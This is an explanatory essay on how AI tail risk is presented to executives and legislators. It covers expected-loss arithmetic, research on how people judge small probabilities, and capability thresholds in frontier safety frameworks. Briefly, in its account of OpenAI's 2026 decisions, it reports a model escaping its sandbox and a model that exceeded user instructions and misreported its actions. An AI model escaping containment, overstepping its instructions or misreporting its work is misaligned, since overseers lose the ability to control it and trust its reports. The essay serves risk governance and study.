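# Presenting tail risk from AI systems to decision makers who must act on it

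## What does a decision maker need to know about a rare catastrophe?

Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from very unlikely, very harmful outcomes. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where the curve thins into a tail at the extreme outcomes. For artificial intelligence (AI), these outcomes include a pandemic that terrorists start with a model's help, or sabotage by AI systems that their operators no longer control. There is no long record of such events from which to estimate how often they happen, but company executives, regulators and legislators still have to act on the risk. They usually receive a summary in the form of a threshold that a model has or hasn't crossed, a word such as "low", a coloured grid, a percentage or a curve.

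### Who decides, and between what

At an AI company, the decision tends to lie with a few senior people who did not write the analysis. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, in-house experts at the company, which makes the Claude models, draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board of directors and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are told of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also involves senior decision makers, through a central review. But the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),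 a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the policies of five leading developers sometimes lack clear decision authority and quantitative thresholds.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists a decision maker's choices as deployment, delay, restriction and additional safeguards. OpenAI faced most of these between June and September 2026. In June, the US administration asked it to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In August, the company paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical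 capabilities*, published the same day, cited preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical".

Then in September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. From this explanation, a reader can learn that the model failed to meet a safety threshold, but not how likely or how bad the harm would have been.

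Governments can also set the rules under which companies decide whether to release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress as of December 2026, all of which would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. An executive deciding whether to release a model this month has its test results, while a legislator has to write a rule for models that do not exist yet. The legislator has to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the risk changes. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, treats this trade-off as central to the problem.

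### Probability, frequency, severity and expected loss

Safety standards define risk as a combination of the severity of a harm and its probability. Severity can be measured in deaths, money or some other unit. A probability means little without a time period. If the chance of an event stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event is about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty.

Yearly frequency is the average number of times an event happens per year over a long run, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. If events occur at random with a yearly frequency *f*, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−*f*). A frequency of 0.1 gives a probability of 9.5%, and a frequency of 0.001 gives 0.09995%. The two numbers are practically the same for rare events, and people who work with such events often use them interchangeably.

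Expected loss combines likelihood with severity. Multiply each possible loss by its probability or yearly frequency, and add up the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × loss₁) + (p₂ × loss₂) + …

In this example, an AI system can cause four kinds of event, A to D. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

| Event | Deaths if it happens | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Share of the total |
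|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.9% |
| C | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| D | 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 90% |
| All four | | | 1,111 | 100% |

The events rank A, B, C, D by likelihood and D, C, B, A by expected loss. D, the event a busy reader would be most inclined to skip, accounts for 90% of the total expected loss.

The word "expected" is misleading here, because no one should expect to see 1,111 deaths in any given year. If the four events occur independently and each happens at most once a year, nobody dies in 89 years out of 100, and in about 99 out of 100 there are ten deaths or none. If a board asks for the system's record over the past twenty years, there is an 80% chance that it contains nothing worse than event A. Such a record would typically show two of these accidents and twenty deaths, an average of one a year, which understates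 the expected loss by a factor of about a thousand. Past experience is a poor guide to tail risk even when a system never changes, and it is a worse guide for AI models, which change every few months.

An activity that kills 1,000 people every year without fail has the same expected loss as event D, but few people would treat the two alike. A society can plan for the steady toll, insure against it and reduce it over time. Event D will probably never happen, but if it does, there may be no good years afterwards to average it against. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that cost-benefit analysis, which weighs expected gains against expected losses, is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. A decision maker therefore needs to know both the expected loss and how much of it comes from the tail. People also tend to misjudge probabilities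 as small as D's, so how a summary presents them matters too.

A decision maker also needs to know the number's reference point. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are in place. An executive deciding on release needs the residual figure, while one deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs both. AI companies increasingly argue instead from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. If existing systems already put the risk of event D at 0.001% a year and a new model would raise it to 0.0012%, the marginal risk is 0.0002% a year, or 200 expected deaths, against an absolute figure of 1,200. Five releases of that size, each compared only with the one before, would double the original risk without any single step looking large. Ziosi and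 colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and they found that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model, or a competitor's.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the five formats

Most of what the public can see of these decisions comes from frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI companies publish on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable models. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have since taken up the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four requirements recurring in US and foreign legislation: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and risk mitigation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the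 EU's code of practice. Companies' frameworks are similar in outline but differ a good deal in substance. For instance, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies.

Five formats cover nearly everything that a framework, a risk report or a law puts in front of a decision maker.

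- A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards or decisions when a model reaches it. An example would be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon.
- A verbal rating gives the level of risk in words, such as "very low". The words may or may not have a numerical meaning attached.
- A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into cells by a likelihood category and an impact category. The cells usually carry colours, from green to red.
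- A numerical probability statement gives the chance that a defined harm happens within a defined period. "A 0.001% chance per year of an event that kills 100 million people" is one.
- An exceedance curve is a graph giving, for every size of loss, how often to expect a loss at least that large. Its horizontal axis shows the size of the loss and its vertical axis the frequency.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, that limit works out to one such failure a century on average. The regulator sets this limit for airlines and manufacturers, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits and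 mostly state them as capability thresholds.

### Five tests for a format

The EU's code of practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, accepts risk estimates in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. According to the same survey, it is still an unsolved problem how to present AI risk estimates so that people can interpret and use them without losing sight of the uncertainty. The decisions above and the four-event example suggest five things to ask of any format.

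1. It preserves the ordering of risks. Someone who reads about all four events should come away ranking D above C, C above B and B above A in expected loss. Money follows the ranking: a safeguard that halves the chance of D saves 500 expected deaths a year, and one that halves the chance of A saves half a death. With a budget for one safeguard, a company that has the order upside down buys almost nothing.

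2. It separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. Decades of operating data could support a figure of 0.001%, and so could an afternoon's guess by three experts. If D's true probability is ten times the stated one, the total rises from 1,111 expected deaths to 10,111; the same mistake about A adds nine. So the total hangs on the very estimate that experience can least support. A decision maker also needs some sense of model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong, and a format that offers one slot for "low" has nowhere to put it.

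3. It states the outcome and the period. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Event D, at 1 in 100,000 a year, would sit between those lines. But the lines limit the risk of death and D is 100 million deaths, so the comparison is worthless, and it only looks sensible as long as nobody spells out the outcome. Leaving out the period does similar damage, since 0.1% could refer to a year, a model's lifetime or a single use.

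4. Its intended readers can read it correctly. That means the actual board member or legislator, who may have no training in statistics and ten minutes to spare. The way to find out is to show people the format and ask them what it says. A format can be accurate in every detail and still fail here, if a sizeable share of its readers take away the wrong ranking or mistake the size of the risk by a factor of a hundred.

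5. It connects to an action. The reader should know what changes if the risk is higher or lower than some level: whether the release goes ahead, waits or needs another safeguard first. In a framework text from METR (2025), the developer compares its assessment results with tiers of risk before deciding whether to proceed. The Federation of American Scientists recommend the same for governments, which should tie a small set of warning indicators to decision points in advance. Their briefing also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive before the chance to act has gone.

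## How do people judge very small probabilities?

People who read that a disaster has a 0.1% chance tend either to give it far more weight than 0.1% justifies or to treat it as if it could not happen. Psychologists and economists have studied both mistakes since the 1970s, often by offering people insurance against a loss and seeing how much they will pay. None of these experiments involved AI. Nearly all the participants were students or other lay people, so whether professionals do better is a separate question.

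### Overweighting

The best-known account of overweighting is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Under the older theory of expected utility, a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, the person uses a decision weight instead, which depends on the probability but usually differs from it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory has this formula for the weight:

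w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, and γ controls how much the weights differ from the probabilities. If γ is 1, each weight equals its probability. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 from people's choices between money gambles.

Event C in the four-event example, which kills 100,000 people, has a probability of 0.1% a year, so p = 0.001. The numerator is 0.001^0.69, or 0.0085, and the denominator is 1.011, so the weight is 0.0084. Someone whose judgments fit the formula treats a 0.1% chance as if it were 0.84%, about eight times the true figure.

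Event D, at 0.001%, gets a weight of 0.035%, which is 35 times its probability. The formula overweights both risks but shrinks the ratio between them. C is 100 times as likely as D and gets only 24 times the weight. If a safeguard cut a risk from C's level to D's, a reader would underrate the improvement by a factor of about four. Both weights are extrapolations, because the gambles behind the estimate had probabilities of 1% or more.

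It's also unclear how well a curve fitted to gambles describes people deciding on a precaution. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) gave 60 students the same choices, described either as gambles or as insurance decisions. Some chose between a 1% chance of losing £400 and a sure loss of £20. Others chose between a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400 and paying £20 to insure it. As the probability of the loss rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% among the gamblers, but only from 100% to 60% among those with luggage. People deciding on insurance overweighted small, medium and moderately large probabilities. Kusev and colleagues found that the weights depended on how easily people could recall similar events, although the experimenters had stated the exact probabilities. A legislator who has just read about an AI system escaping its test environment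 may give the same 0.1% risk more weight than one who hasn't.

The formula also doesn't predict individual choices well. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people, including how they weighted probabilities. They then used seventeen models, including prospect theory, to predict the same people's insurance choices. All the models did poorly, and many did worse than random guesses.

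### Treating the risk as zero

Many homeowners in flood and earthquake zones buy no insurance. This is puzzling because the ratio of weight to probability in the formula grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the formula held for even the smallest probabilities, people would be most eager to insure against the rarest disasters. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) studied insurance in the laboratory to investigate this puzzle.

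Slovic and colleagues asked participants to imagine drawing a ball from an urn. Drawing a blue ball meant losing points unless they had bought insurance. One urn had a single blue ball among 1,000, with a loss of 1,000 points, while another had 250 blue balls and a loss of 4 points. For every urn, the expected loss and the price of insurance were both one point. A person who dislikes risk should insure against the large, rare loss first, but people bought more insurance against the small, likely losses. One explanation they discuss is that people refuse to protect themselves at all against losses below some probability.

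This finding has not replicated well. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure*, recounts the attempts to repeat it. In 1980, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker used money instead of points and got the opposite result. In 1994, Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville asked about each risk separately, and people preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. When the researchers grouped the questions as in the original experiment, most participants showed no clear preference. Theil then ran the experiment with 118 students in Vienna, stating each probability as a number of losses per thousand instead of describing an urn.

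| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 urns (points) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 28.2% |

Theil used monetary losses a hundred times larger than the points, and again set the premium equal to the expected loss. Theil concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of how the experiment presented the probabilities and losses. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, also tried to remove the flaws of earlier designs, and their participants likewise bought more insurance against the less likely losses.

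So it would be wrong to tell a board that people generally care more about small, likely harms than about large, unlikely ones. The threshold idea has better support. Even among Theil's students, 40% preferred to go without insurance against the largest loss, though the price included no profit margin. Some people insure eagerly against a rare loss while others ignore it, and the average across the two groups can rise or fall depending on the details of the experiment.

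McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found this split directly. An earlier paper by McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987), *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, describes the experiments. (Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.) Eight students at a time watched an experimenter put 100 red and white chips into a bag. Drawing a white chip earned everyone $1, and drawing a red one cost anyone without insurance $4. Before each draw, the students bid for four insurance policies. The top four bidders each got a policy and paid the fifth-highest bid, so students had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the insurance was worth. Everyone had seen the chips, so nobody could misunderstand the probability.

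With 20 or more red chips in the bag, the average bid was close to the expected loss. With one red chip, the average bid was about two and a half times the expected loss, which looks like the overweighting that prospect theory predicts. But more than a quarter of these bids were zero, and some were as high as 50 times the expected loss. McClelland and colleagues point out that a decision weight for such a case averages two kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't describe a typical person.

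They suggest that people first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about. Those who decide it isn't bid zero. The rest start from the size of the loss and adjust downwards, because the loss will probably not happen, but they stop a little too soon. In the data, the average person who bid anything covered 97.7% of the distance from the full loss to the expected loss. This small error distorts the bid more when the event is rarer. With a 40% chance of losing $4, the expected loss is $1.60, and stopping 2.3% short adds about five cents, or about 3%. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is four cents and the same shortfall adds about nine, so the bid is more than three times too high.

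Practice did not remove the split, which persisted over 50 rounds of a second experiment with a 1% chance of losing $40 per round. In groups that went through more than 100 draws, students who paid about a dollar each time spent about $100 to avoid one expected loss of $40. Students who usually bought insurance often went broke, while those who always bid zero typically lost $40 once and came out ahead. McClelland and colleagues concluded that for risks like these, risk communication should aim to encourage people to dismiss the risk.

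That advice makes sense for a $40 loss that recurs often, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a reader who dismisses event D in the four-event example dismisses most of the expected loss. The advice also assumes that the stated probability is right. Participants in the laboratory could check it by counting the chips. Residents near a hazardous landfill in Monterey Park, California, also split into an unconcerned group and a very worried one, but McClelland and colleagues concede that the worried residents might eventually prove correct.

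If ten directors on a company board read "a 1% chance" and respond as the students did, two or three will treat it as nothing and most of the others will overrate it. They may then think they disagree about the evidence, even though they have all read the same evidence and understood the number.

### Learning from a report and learning from experience

The students also bid less after a long run of white chips and more after a red chip, though the chance of drawing a red chip next hadn't changed. More generally, people respond differently to a probability when they experience its outcomes than when they only read about it.

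Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) compared what they call decisions from description, in which people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with decisions from experience, in which people learn by sampling the options themselves. Tyszka and Sawicki (2011), in *Affective and Cognitive Factors Influencing Sensitivity to Probabilistic Information*, summarise the finding that people choose as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn of them from experience.

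Part of the explanation is that people take few samples. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiments, the median was 15 draws per problem. Someone who draws 15 times from a bag with one red chip in a hundred has an 86% chance of never seeing it. But the effect may not come from small samples alone. Tyszka and Sawicki asked 161 female students to imagine planning a child who might have a genetic disease, at five probabilities from 1% to 20%. Some read a frequency such as "three in one hundred". Others watched a rapid sequence of 100 photographs of children, in which exactly the right number had the disease, so no one could miss the rare cases through an unlucky sample. Those who watched the photographs still worried less about the same probability. The photographs did not help people tell the five probabilities apart in this study, but they did in a second study with emotionally charged material.

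People who decide on AI releases learn about the risk of catastrophe both from reports and from their own experience of past releases, nearly all of which went without disaster. The experiments give some reason to expect a new director to be more alarmed by a report than a colleague who has seen ten uneventful releases, even though those ten releases are almost no evidence about an event as rare as C.

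### Telling one small probability from another

Even a reader who neither dismisses a small probability nor wildly exaggerates it has to notice when one probability is much smaller than another in order to compare two options. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether lay people can do this. The researchers described a chemical plant and the likelihood of a serious accident there, such as a discharge of toxic chemicals. They also compared this risk with others, including death in a car accident, and examined whether people could tell which plants were safer.

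Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people can judge differences between low probabilities only if they have fairly rich context, in particular comparison scenarios that sit at known points on the probability scale and evoke people's own feelings about risk. The explanation rests on the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is that a number has little influence on a judgment if people can't tell whether it is high or low for its kind. Most people know that 40 degrees Celsius is a hot day, but few know whether 1 in 100,000 is a high risk for a chemical plant. Someone who sees that figure alone may react just as they would to 1 in a million.

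Michael Siegrist and colleagues got a similar result in a later study of medical risk, which compared four formats for telling people the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Tyszka and Sawicki report that people distinguished between two levels of that risk in only one format, a scale that placed it among other risks, such as that of any chromosomal anomaly.

A comparison can make a likelihood easier to grasp but still mislead about the overall risk. Seat belt research from 1978 used a figure of about 1 in 100,000 for the chance of a serious accident on a single car trip. Event D has the same probability per year, so the comparison would give a board some feeling for how unlikely D is. But a presenter who uses it has to say that it compares only likelihoods, and that one figure is per trip and the other per year.

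People can be extremely insensitive to a small probability when the probability is itself uncertain. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, ran an insurance experiment with large amounts of real money and very small probabilities of loss. They gave some participants exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones. In both conditions, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts, much as in the experiments with chips. Ambiguity reduced the share who would pay nothing and raised what the others would pay. But making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. How worried they were mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, had also found that people's concern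 about the loss mattered much more than how likely they thought it was.

This result matters for AI because every estimate of a catastrophe from AI is ambiguous. If a board responded as these participants did, analysts could raise their estimate for event D a thousandfold between two risk reports, from 0.001% a year to 1%, and the board would still spend about the same amount on safeguards.

Many decision makers may not look for probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on rare, high-stakes choices, cites a study in which only 22% of people asked for probabilities when they evaluated risky managerial decisions. Of the others in that study who were given precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned probability when they talked through their reasoning.

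### Vivid harms

Strong feelings about a harm may further weaken the influence of its probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call this probability neglect, in which people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. Their main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people to imagine a study that carried a risk of a short, painful electric shock. The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Other participants faced a $20 penalty instead, and they would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of it as to avoid a 1% chance.

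Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a similar test on law students, based on real choices about arsenic in drinking water. Each student named the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half of them also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. At Harvard, students who read the plain version would pay $241 on average to remove the larger risk and $59 to remove the smaller. With the gruesome description, the averages were $250 and $211. The description added little to what students already knew about cancer, but it almost removed the effect of a tenfold difference in probability. The samples were small, with at most 19 students in the groups whose size the paper gives.

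Anger at whoever caused a risk seems to work in a similar way. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and William Hallman (1998) compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People responded more strongly to the higher of two risk levels for radon, but about equally to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for nuclear waste. Outrage over the waste had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. If this carries over, the public may react about as strongly to a 1 in a million chance that a company's product will cause a catastrophe as to a 1 in 100,000 chance.

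The evidence for emotion's role is weaker than the evidence that people are generally insensitive to small probabilities. When the Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, a choice between cash and a kiss from a film star, the effect did not appear. In Tyszka and Sawicki's first study, some participants saw photographs of a more severe form of the disease and others saw a milder form, but this made no difference. There is decent evidence that dread raises concern, but whether it also makes people less sensitive to differences in probability, and by how much, probably depends on the setting.

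Sunstein and Zeckhauser treat probability neglect mainly as a cause of overreaction, for example to terrorism and sniper attacks. But a response that barely changes with probability can also cause underreaction. People who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a near-certain one may well be paying too much in the first case, and may be paying too little in the second. Decision makers who keep the same level of concern about AI catastrophes whatever the estimate will overreact if the true risk is tiny and underreact if it is large. This applies only to people who are thinking about the risk, since someone who has already dismissed it would pay nothing to reduce it.

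A presenter can't easily avoid this, since a board can't judge a risk without knowing what the harm would be. Reassuring people can also make them more worried. In research cited by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, discussing a low-probability risk made it easier to picture, and people became more concerned even when most of what they heard was trustworthy assurance that harm was extremely unlikely.

### Denominators and numbers of deaths

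A common recommendation is to replace percentages with frequencies, so that "3%" becomes "3 people in 100". Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people understand frequencies better because they see them in everyday life. But frequencies lead to denominator neglect, where people focus on the number of cases and give too little attention to the total.

Tyszka and Sawicki describe two demonstrations. Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a draw from one of two bowls, one with 9 winning beans in 100 and the other with 1 in 10. Many people chose the bowl with nine winners, although it gave them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated a cause as riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it was described as killing 12.86 in 100, which is the same rate.

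A presenter could therefore make event C seem more or less likely by writing its probability as "100 in 100,000" or "1 in 1,000". Mixing denominators in a table makes the problem worse. If the table lists C as "1 in 1,000" and D as "1 in 100,000", both entries start with 1, and a hurried reader may miss that C is 100 times as likely as D. Using a common denominator, "100 in 100,000" and "1 in 100,000", makes the entries harder to misread.

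People can be just as insensitive to the size of the harm, a tendency known as scope insensitivity. Kunreuther and colleagues report a study in which Paul Slovic and others asked separate groups of people to value new airport safety equipment. One group read only that it would save 150 lives. Each of the other groups read only that it would save a particular percentage of 150 lives, between 85% and 98%. People valued the equipment more highly when told it would save more than 90% of the 150 lives than when told it would save all of them, probably because "98%" sounds like an excellent result, while it is hard to judge whether 150 lives is a lot.

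In the four-event example, this insensitivity is enough to reverse the order of the two worst risks. A reader who thinks of both C and D as "terrible" and compares only their likelihoods will judge C to be 100 times as serious as D, although D's expected loss is ten times as large. A reader who also overlooks the probabilities will see no difference between them. The groups in the airport study never saw the alternatives side by side, and if they had, few people would probably have preferred saving 147 lives to saving 150. This is a reason to present C and D side by side, with deaths and probabilities written out in full, instead of in separate chapters.

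### The stated period

People take a yearly risk more seriously when they see the probability it adds up to over a longer period. Kunreuther and colleagues give the example of a firm considering earthquake protection for a plant with a 25-year life. Managers are far more likely to take the risk seriously if they hear that the chance of at least one earthquake is 1 in 5 over the 25 years than if they hear that it is 1 in 100 in any given year, although both figures describe about the same risk. Similarly, the seat belt research found that people were more willing to wear a belt when they heard that their chance of a serious accident was 1 in 3 over 50 years of driving than when they heard the figure for a single trip.

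Event C has a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year. If that chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 30 years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3.0%. The chance in a single month is about 0.008%. All three figures describe the same risk, but some readers who would dismiss the yearly figure will pay attention to the 30-year one. A presenter can therefore raise or lower the alarm just by choosing the period.

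The calculation is sound for a plant that sits on the same geological fault for 25 years, but much less so for AI, where the models and their safeguards keep changing. Suppose the probability of event C starts at 0.1% a year. If it doubles every year, the cumulative chance passes 3% after five years instead of thirty. If it halves every year, the cumulative chance never gets above about 0.2%. So a 30-year figure for an AI system mostly reflects an assumption about the trend, and somebody who reads "3% over 30 years" can't tell what that assumption is.

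A company could instead state the probability for the period that its decision covers, such as the three to six months until Anthropic's next risk report. But for event C that would be 0.05% at most, which is even easier to dismiss than the yearly figure. Giving the probabilities for a short and a longer period together, and stating the assumed trend, would at least let the reader see how the two are related. The earthquake and seat belt examples compare one period with another, so they don't show how people respond when given both.

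## What does a capability threshold tell a decision maker?

A model crosses a capability threshold when it has a particular ability, so a decision maker who reads that a model has or hasn't crossed one doesn't have to judge a small probability. This avoids most of the mistakes people make with figures like 0.001%. But it also means that whoever wrote the threshold has already judged how much risk is acceptable, usually without writing that judgment down.

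At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies were increasingly using capabilities, and that it was unclear whether these capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

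### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A capability threshold comes from a chain of reasoning about how a harm could happen. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types.

1. The company describes a threat scenario. Here, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

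2. It identifies the ability that would let a model bring this about. In this case, the model would have to give such people significant help.

3. It chooses tests to stand in for that ability. Nobody can ask novices to build a real weapon, so testers might use questions about laboratory work, or have novices attempt a harmless part of the task with and without the model.

4. It compares the results with the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic used to specify the tests in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing.

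5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies the safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, as well as access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

A mistake at any step can make the verdict misleading. Tests can saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research. Safeguards can also fail after a threshold has triggered them. The same post describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that it had not noticed. The gap led the company to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, a director who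 knew that the threshold had triggered the safeguards would have underestimated the risk.

### Three companies' thresholds for hacking

Thresholds for the same kind of harm can differ greatly between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds for hacking.

| Company and policy | Threshold for hacking | What the company has to establish |
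|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025, "High" level | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | The model would help enough with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm the model would add, compared with a world without generative AI |
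| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | None. The May 2025 version mentioned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" but left the threshold undecided | Nothing |

OpenAI can decide whether a model has crossed its threshold largely by testing the model. Google DeepMind also has to forecast what attackers would do with the model and how well their targets would defend themselves. Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, but point out that a model could cross OpenAI's without yet crossing Google DeepMind's.

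OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might reach this level. An Anthropic model with the same abilities would not have crossed any threshold, because Anthropic tests for hacking ability but has no commitment tied to the result. If both companies tell a legislator that their models have crossed no thresholds, the legislator learns about hacking ability only from OpenAI's statement.

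### The case for thresholds

Capability thresholds are popular largely because companies can test whether a model has reached them. Koessler and colleagues compare them with thresholds based on training compute and on estimated risk. Training compute is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only to filter for models that need a closer look. Decisions would ideally be based on estimates of the risk itself, but these are still highly unreliable. Capabilities track risk better than compute does and are easier to evaluate than risk.

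A threshold can also tie a finding to an action before anyone knows the finding. A company that waits for the test results before it decides what they should lead to will be making that decision with a finished product and a launch date. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, dealt with this directly. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. (GovAI is a research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI.)

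Anthropic's thresholds have been less closely tied to its actions since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. For each threshold, it now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Otherwise, it says it may pause but doesn't promise to. So a director who learns that a model has crossed one of these thresholds can find out which safeguards Anthropic plans, but can't conclude that the company will delay the model's development or deployment.

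### What a threshold leaves out

The harm that a model adds depends on how many people try to misuse it, how much it raises their chance of success, and how bad a successful attack is. A capability test mainly measures the second. Suppose a model raises the chance of success for an attempted biological attack from 1% to 2%. If there is one attempt every ten years, the model adds 0.001 successful attacks a year, which is about the likelihood of event C in the four-event example. If there are ten attempts a year, it adds 0.1, a hundred times as many. The model gets the same test result in both cases, so it falls on the same side of the threshold.

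The number of attempts is part of the threat environment, along with the attackers' money and skill and the defences they face. This environment can change even if the model doesn't. A war or a new terrorist movement could suddenly multiply the risk, but a report that lists only which thresholds the model has crossed would stay the same.

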